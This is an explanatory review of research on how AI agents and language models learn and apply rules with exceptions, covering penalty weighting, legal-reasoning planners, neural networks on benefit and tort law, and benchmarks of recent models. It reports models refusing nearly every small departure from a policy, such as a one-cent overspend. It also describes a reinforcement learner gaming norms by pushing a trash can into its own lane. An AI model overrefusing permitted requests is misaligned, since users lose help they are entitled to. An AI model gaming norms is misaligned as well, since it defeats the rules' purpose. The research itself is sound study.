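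Their search therefore uses a relaxed ranking to compare policies:

rating = average score / maximum score + the sum over all norms of bʷ × (1 − violations / maximum violations)

The exponent w is higher for more important norms, and b determines how strict the ranking is. Suppose two policies have equal scores, but the first complies with the top norm (w = 2) one percentage point more often and with the lesser norm (w = 1) 20 points less often. The first policy gains 0.01 × b² and loses 0.2 × b, so its rating is higher only if b is above 20. Neufeld and colleagues set b to 10. When they recalculated the ratings for "hungry and vegetarian" with larger values of b, compliance with "hungry" improved slightly, while compliance with the lesser norm fell sharply.

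This makes sense for risks that nobody can eliminate. But it requires somebody to decide how many small violations justify a serious one, which a strict ranking does not. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) allows both kinds of priority. In answer set programming (ASP), a solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit a program's rules. The solver may violate a weak constraint for a penalty, and each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver minimizes the total weight of violations at the highest level first, and considers lower levels only to break ties.

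For example, taking a child to the hospital in an emergency can be on a higher level than meeting a friend for dinner, so no number of dinners outweighs it. If three small duties together matter as much as one large duty, all four can share a level, with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 3. For a driver, hitting someone could be on its own level, above crossing a line and blocking a junction. Levels work best when the outcomes are known. If the agent has to compare risks, even a tiny chance of hitting someone outweighs everything on the lower levels, so the car never leaves the garage.

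Hatschka and colleagues also encountered the problem with Rule 4. In their version of the fence example, the ban on fences exempts cottages by the sea instead of dog owners. They had to add the seaside exception to the rule about white fences too, because otherwise the owner of a lawful fence would still have had to paint it white.

### Gaming the norms

An agent can escape a penalty without serving the norm's purpose by ending the game before a deadline. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* studies a related problem it calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms, as the car did when it pushed a trash can into its own lane. A restraining bolt would reverse that car's penalty too. Writing the norms more carefully would help but would probably not be enough, according to the thesis, because designers have overlooked conceptual flaws many times in the history of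 computing.

The thesis proposes a pipeline in which advisers represent different people with a stake in the agent's behavior, such as its user and the police. The advisers exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a reinforcement learner trains on the result. Another program extracts arguments for exceptions from data about behavior. The thesis rejects adding moral judgments to the task reward, because the agent could then trade compliance for reward. Its agent instead compares actions first by compliance and then by reward, so a large reward can't outweigh a violation. However, this approach again raises the question of how much risk to accept.

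### Applying the law during planning

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) keeps the rules separate from the learned parts of the system. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a 3-by-3 grid whose center is off limits. A neural network called a world model predicts from a camera image where each push would leave the cube. Another program applies the rules using defeasible deontic logic, and the planner uses its conclusions to choose a push.

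One version of the robot discards every plan that it predicts will break the law. Another only adds a penalty for each violation, equal to half the width of a cell. It can therefore choose a plan that breaks the law once over a lawful one if that plan brings the cube at least half a cell closer to the goal. The penalty version reached its goal in 96% of runs but kept the cube entirely out of the forbidden area in only about 45%. The strict version reached its goal in 66% of runs and kept the cube out in 65%. A robot with no law kept the cube out in about 11%.

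The strict robot still broke the law in a third of its runs, mainly because it mispredicted where the cube would end up. With exact positions from the simulator, it complied in 93% of runs. Without them, a 4-centimeter safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 65% to 89%. Errors also created false duties: in 68 of the 129 cases where the robot inferred that it had to move the cube out of the center, the cube wasn't there.

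Compliance also depends on what "in the center" means. The strict robot obeyed this ban in 66% of runs if any part of the cube counts at any point on its path, but in 98% of the same runs if only the cube's midpoint counts, and only when the cube is at rest. The law's text doesn't specify which measure is right.

### When the norms change

If lawmakers repeal Rule 2, an engineer can delete its column from the table of penalties, and crossing around a van again carries a 5-point penalty. The table keeps a separate entry for each rule and exception, which a flat cost function does not. But the trained agent has learned only from the totals. AIhub explains that the original version of normative restraining bolts requires retraining when norms change.

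Searching for penalties can take a lot of computing time. Each search trains five agents for each of 100 combinations of penalties. Training one Pac-Man agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a search with agents trained that long would take about 2,500 hours on one core. The ordered version can switch individual norms off and on, but the Pac-Man agents learn from a single total because standard deep-learning software doesn't support separate objectives.

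The robot arm can adapt without retraining because its planner consults the rules before each push. In one experiment, a new law suddenly required the robot to return the cube to its starting cell and revoked any permission to be in the center. The cube was in the center in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of these the robot had been there lawfully a moment earlier. The robot moved the cube out within one step in 114 of those 152 runs. The legal reasoning took about 17 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push.

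Penalties may also need to change when the norms stay the same, for instance if a delivery company starts rewarding its cars for speed. The priority of Rule 3 over Rule 2 doesn't depend on the car's rewards.

For the same reason, the size of a penalty doesn't show how serious a violation is. In the Merchant game, Neufeld and colleagues set the penalty at 5 for entering a dangerous area and at 120 for refusing to give up the goods there. The second penalty is larger because it has to outweigh the value of the goods, not because refusing is 24 times as bad. A program that infers penalties from demonstrations has a similar problem, because it can learn how much temptation the demonstrators resisted but not how much more they would have resisted.

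## Whether accurate learners have learned the exceptions

Researchers usually judge a learner by how often its verdicts are right. A learner can score well without having learned an exception, because many exceptions decide only a few cases. Suppose an obstacle blocks a car's lane in 5% of the situations in a test, and there is oncoming traffic in a fifth of those. A car that never crosses the solid line is right 96% of the time, while one that crosses at every obstacle is right 99% of the time, even though all its errors are crossings into oncoming traffic. Researchers can check what a learner has learned by generating cases from known rules, training it on the cases and verdicts without showing it the rules, and then testing each rule separately.

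### Six conditions for a benefit

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented the hospital-visit benefit that Johnston and Governatori later used to test HeRO. An applicant has to meet all six conditions:

1. The applicant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is married to the patient.
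4. The applicant is not abroad.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, each with 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones. Half the applicants met every condition. The other half consisted of six groups of 200, each designed to fail one particular condition, with the remaining features set at random. Bench-Capon trained three neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers. On 2,000 new cases, they got 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% right.

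He then varied the age of an applicant who met all the other conditions. The two smaller networks approved this applicant at any age, even in childhood. The largest network, which was also the least accurate, used age but set the thresholds far too low, with a gap of 15 years between men and women instead of five. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

Bench-Capon explains the high scores with a counting argument. A network that has learned only that applicants must be married to the patient rejects the 200 applicants designed to fail that condition, plus the roughly half of the other 1,000 ineligible applicants who fail it by chance. A network that has learned k of the six conditions wrongly approves about (1,200 − 200k) / 2ᵏ applicants.

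| Conditions known | Ineligible applicants rejected, out of 1,200 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 97% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99% |

Only 25 of the 2,400 cases can show that a network has not learned the last two conditions. When Bench-Capon tested the networks on data in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, their accuracy dropped to between 72% and 77%. If half the applicants in the test data were eligible, as in the training data, a network that had learned four conditions perfectly would have scored about 83%. The networks had therefore probably learned some of the other four imperfectly too.

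### Training on cases that fail one condition

The remedy was to train the networks on the same kind of data. If an applicant fails only the age condition, nothing else can account for the rejection. After this training, the two smaller networks got about 98% right on the harder test, but the largest never learned the new training data properly. The smaller networks put the pension age at 45 for women and 50 for men, which is 15 years too low for both but has the correct gap. They scored 99.25% and 99.00% on the original test, almost the same as before, so that test could not have shown which training was better.

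Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and more data. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2022) give the full results in a longer paper with the same main title. These are the average accuracies over 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer:

| Training data | Original test | Test with single failures | Age condition | Distance condition |
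|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 cases with single failures | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases with single failures | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Learners trained on 2,400 well-chosen cases learned the two difficult conditions better than those trained on 50,000 ordinary ones. Yet an engineer who looked only at the original test would have chosen the ordinary cases at both training-set sizes.

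The two conditions were simple enough for the networks to learn. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant features, networks trained on ordinary cases got about 98% or more right on both. In the full problem, the other conditions had made these two almost unnecessary for a high score.

Bench-Capon thought that real claims might resemble the single-failure data, since people with no chance of qualifying rarely apply. Many constraint-learning methods instead get their failing cases from an agent that doesn't yet know the rules. Such an agent may speed, cross the line and run a red light on the same trip. A learner that compares this trip with a lawful one can attribute the difference to any of the three violations, much as Bench-Capon's networks could account for most rejections without using age.

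The remedy also requires knowing the conditions in advance. Bench-Capon tried to find them by examining a trained network, but two irrelevant features seemed to matter more than the applicant's sex. For traffic law, an engineer can take the conditions from the text and generate pairs of situations that differ in one fact, such as a van with a bus approaching and the same van with no bus. An unwritten norm has no text to consult, so somebody first has to suspect that a fact matters before generating pairs that test it.

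Experts can also supply the missing conditions one case at a time. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* describes a project in which an expert explained why a rule-learning program had misclassified particular applicants. After six explanations, the program's rules were highly accurate, with only a slightly wrong distance.

### Which condition did the tort law networks miss?

Steging and colleagues also tested networks on a real law with exceptions. Under the Dutch civil code, people must repair damage they cause through an unlawful act that is imputable to them, which means they are answerable for it. The formal version has two exceptions:

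- Violating a right or a statutory duty is not unlawful if there is a ground of justification.
- Violating a statutory duty does not create liability if the duty was not meant to prevent this kind of damage.

Ten yes/no features make 1,024 possible cases, of which 112 create a duty to repair. Steging and colleagues trained networks on 500 examples, half with the duty and half without, which covered about 35% of the possible cases. The networks got 97% to 98% of all 1,024 cases right, but Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability".

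The paper swaps the definitions of imputability and unlawfulness, so the name of that condition needs checking. Its formula for "unlawfulness" uses fault, law and common opinion, which are the code's three grounds for imputability, as quoted in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*. The test set that the paper calls "Imputability" is nevertheless named correctly, so imputability is the condition the networks learned worst. That set has 128 cases, which is the number produced by varying the three grounds while everything else favors liability; 16 of those cases have no duty to repair. Varying the features for unlawfulness instead would produce 168 cases, 56 of them without a duty.

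The same formula shows how little accuracy a learner would lose by ignoring part of the law:

| What the learner ignores | Wrong verdicts, out of 1,024 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imputability | 16 | 98.4% |
| The exception for justified acts | 28 | 97.3% |
| The exception for the duty's purpose | 42 | 95.9% |
| Unlawfulness | 56 | 94.5% |
| Whether there was any damage | 112 | 89.1% |

A learner that ignored imputability but knew everything else would have been slightly more accurate than any of the three networks. The training data also contained little evidence of the condition. Of the 250 training examples without a duty to repair, imputability alone would have decided only four or five on average, compared with 50 in a set designed like Bench-Capon's second one.

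"Largely ignored" is a fair description of two of the networks but too strong for the one with two hidden layers, which made at most seven errors in the 16 cases where the act was not imputable and so got more than half of them right. The paper reports that the largest network imposed a duty in 87.5% of these cases, but its average accuracy of 91.5% on that test allows at most 11 errors, or 68%.

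Steging and colleagues did not test the exception for justified acts separately, but their results show that the networks had learned at least part of it. The unlawfulness test includes 56 cases without a duty, of which 28 involve a justified violation and 28 involve no violation. A learner that ignored justification would have got 83% of the test right, and the networks averaged 93% to 96%. Even if all their errors were on justified violations, they would have got more than half of those 28 cases right.

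In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), the team repeated the exercise for the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, using 5,000 artificial cases with 32 factors and five legal issues. They scored networks on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is no better than chance. Networks trained on ordinary cases scored 99.5 overall but only 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complex issues. Training on cases with a single failed issue raised those two scores to 98.3 and 99.1.

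The advantage was greatest with small data sets, which are common in law. It also held when the researchers randomly flipped features, up to about 40% of them in the single-issue tests. As with the experiments on weighing reasons, these results do not show how a learner would cope with people who all make the same mistake.

In all these experiments, the learner received verdicts for both sides and a complete list of the relevant features. An agent that only watches behavior has neither, so it would probably do no better than these learners did.

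### Language models and legal factors

A language model can read the law, including its exceptions. When it gets a case wrong, the problem is usually in applying an exception and not in discovering one. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tests this skill with CATO's factors. Each of its three tasks has 253 examples, and a program calculates the correct answers:

1. List the differences between a new case and a precedent that could make the precedent a poor guide.
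2. For one such difference, decide whether a lawyer could emphasize it and whether the opponent could downplay it.
3. List every difference that a lawyer could emphasize and the opponent could not downplay.

The second task contains a kind of exception. A factor may weakly support a legal concern, but a strong factor for the other side blocks that support. The model has to detect the block before it can determine whether the opponent has a substitute argument.

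All the models, which date from 2025, got the first task completely right. On the second, the reasoning models' accuracy ranged from 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for GPT-5. A version of Qwen3 without reasoning got 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing two yes/no answers. On the third task, the reasoning models got between 11% and 34% right, and the version of Qwen3 without reasoning got none.

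The drop on the third task is partly due to the scoring, because one wrong item makes the whole list wrong. Suppose a list requires four independent judgments. A model that gets 79% of them right, as the reasoning version of Qwen3 did on the second task, would complete 38% of the lists correctly. Its actual score was 34%. By the same calculation, GPT-5's 92% would give 72%, but no model scored above 34%, so combining the steps must have been difficult in itself for GPT-5.

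The paper's title refers to the finding that models reasoned longer when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used 45% more text for incorrect answers than for correct ones. This is weak evidence that long reasoning causes errors, since hard questions probably lead to both. Qwen3's results with and without reasoning are better evidence, and they favor reasoning.

### Exceptions inside exceptions

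*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers then ran each of the seven failed cases ten more times, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong.

At 90% accuracy, the model would have wrongly rejected the same seven eligible applicants every time, so the risk of error was not one in ten for every applicant. Telling the model to check each exemption separately reduced these wrongful rejections from seven to four, but added 20 wrongful approvals and lowered accuracy to 65%.

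By April, the error rate on the same law had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, though the model's name hadn't changed. GPT-5.4's accuracy on an insurance policy similarly rose from 96.6% to 100%. Simpson and colleagues see such unannounced changes as the main problem for regulated work, because a test result may no longer describe the model in use.

They recommend having language models write the rules and a separate program apply them. Their company is deploying such a program for immigration cases, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The program's perfect score on their own 225 cases is expected, because the answer key comes from the same formal rules. The program was also more accurate than the three language models on a better test, which used 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks.

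*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models translate law into rules, using 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, American tax law, European data protection law and company policies. Models had to turn each provision into a tree showing which clause limits which and where each clause appears in the text. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse when exceptions were more deeply nested, even when the researchers controlled for length.

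The models usually found the relevant phrases but often attached them to the wrong part of the rule. In the solid-line example, "unless traffic is oncoming" limits the permission to pass obstacles. If a model attached it to the ban instead, the rule would let drivers cross only when traffic was oncoming.

Writing out the tree first improved the final answers mainly when an exception decided the outcome. In other cases, it sometimes made them worse. The trade-off was different in *DeonticBench* (2026), where models such as GPT-5.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated rules into Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program. Many of the programs ran but gave wrong answers. Models that worked through Prolog made fewer errors than those that answered directly, but declined to answer more often.

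An agent may also have to find the relevant exception in a long rulebook. *RuleWeaver* (August 2026) tested eleven models on scenarios with a set of 200 rules, five of which were relevant. When the rules came from one source, Kimi K2.6 found 73% of the relevant ones, more than any other model. GPT-5.5 had the highest reasoning score, about 54, and scores on exceptions were consistently low. Stronger models have come out since, so these numbers probably understate what the best systems can now do, but they still show that an average over all rules can hide poor performance on exceptions.

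### Finding an exception in the data

*ABD* (2026) comes closer to learning from behavior because models must discover the exception themselves. Each problem has a rule that normally holds and several small artificial worlds in which some observations contradict it. The model must write a logical condition for "abnormal" that removes the contradictions in all the worlds, and a solver checks the result.

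A condition can pass this check and still be useless. If it marked every situation on the road as abnormal, for example, no crossing would contradict the ban, but the ban would never apply. Conditions that mark fewer things as abnormal are therefore rated better. Strong models usually find a valid condition, so the number of things it marks is more informative than whether it is valid.

*ABD* also tells the model which rule is the default, which neither HeRO nor an agent that only watches drivers is told.

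### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

People also make exceptions that no rule mentions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people whether cutting in line was acceptable in different situations. People's answers depended on the circumstances. Someone who steps to the front to pick up a forgotten jacket, for example, hardly delays anyone. The researchers modeled these judgments as preferences that depend on the features of the situation.

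Because this design asks people what is acceptable, it also covers situations in which someone could cut in but would rather wait.

Early language models did little better than chance at predicting when people would allow exceptions to rules such as the one against cutting in line, according to earlier research described in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025). Many models predicted either that people would always allow exceptions or that they never would.

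DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues asked 303 Americans and 13 models to make such decisions themselves. Each of their ten scenarios has a simple policy and six versions of a request to depart from it. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. At $10.01, 92% of people bought it. Most models refused almost every request, however small the departure.

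The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models on all 60 requests, and less often than Google's models, the most flexible group, on 48 of them.

Asking the models to apply an ethical theory made little difference. When GPT-4o had to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, it decided that spending the extra cent might upset the friend. Step-by-step reasoning only reduced the average gap between GPT-4o mini's refusal rates and those of humans from 45 to 41 percentage points.

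### Training on answers and explanations

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, worked better. The researchers used either people's yes/no answers or their answers with explanations, such as "It's only a penny more". The table gives the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
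| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes/no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call explanations critical for alignment. GPT-4o's results support this, especially since it had only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 yes/no answers. But Gemini did better with yes/no answers. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven because OpenAI's system rejected some of the training data, so the two kinds of training covered different scenarios. The safer conclusion is that explanations can make up for having few examples, as experience with ripple-down rules and legal precedents also suggests.

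In the last row, Gemini was surprisingly closer to people on scenarios it had not trained on than on those it had. This may be because it had mostly learned to say yes more often. The researchers tested this by shuffling the six versions of each request. The models' refusal rates matched people's much better in the true order, so the models had also learned to treat small departures differently from large ones.

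The gap is a questionable measure of whether a model has learned an exception. When a customer lived 0.01 miles outside a pizza chain's delivery area, 60% of people accepted the order and 40% refused. A model that always accepted would agree with the majority, but its acceptance rate would be 40 points higher than people's. To close that gap, it would have to refuse 40% of identical orders.

A model that matches people's behavior can also copy their violations. In one scenario, a family earned one dollar a month too much to receive food stamps immediately, and 79% of participants said they would hand them over anyway. The study asked participants what they would do, not whether a welfare officer has the authority to do it. A model trained on these answers would learn to grant the request, whether or not the law contains such an exception.
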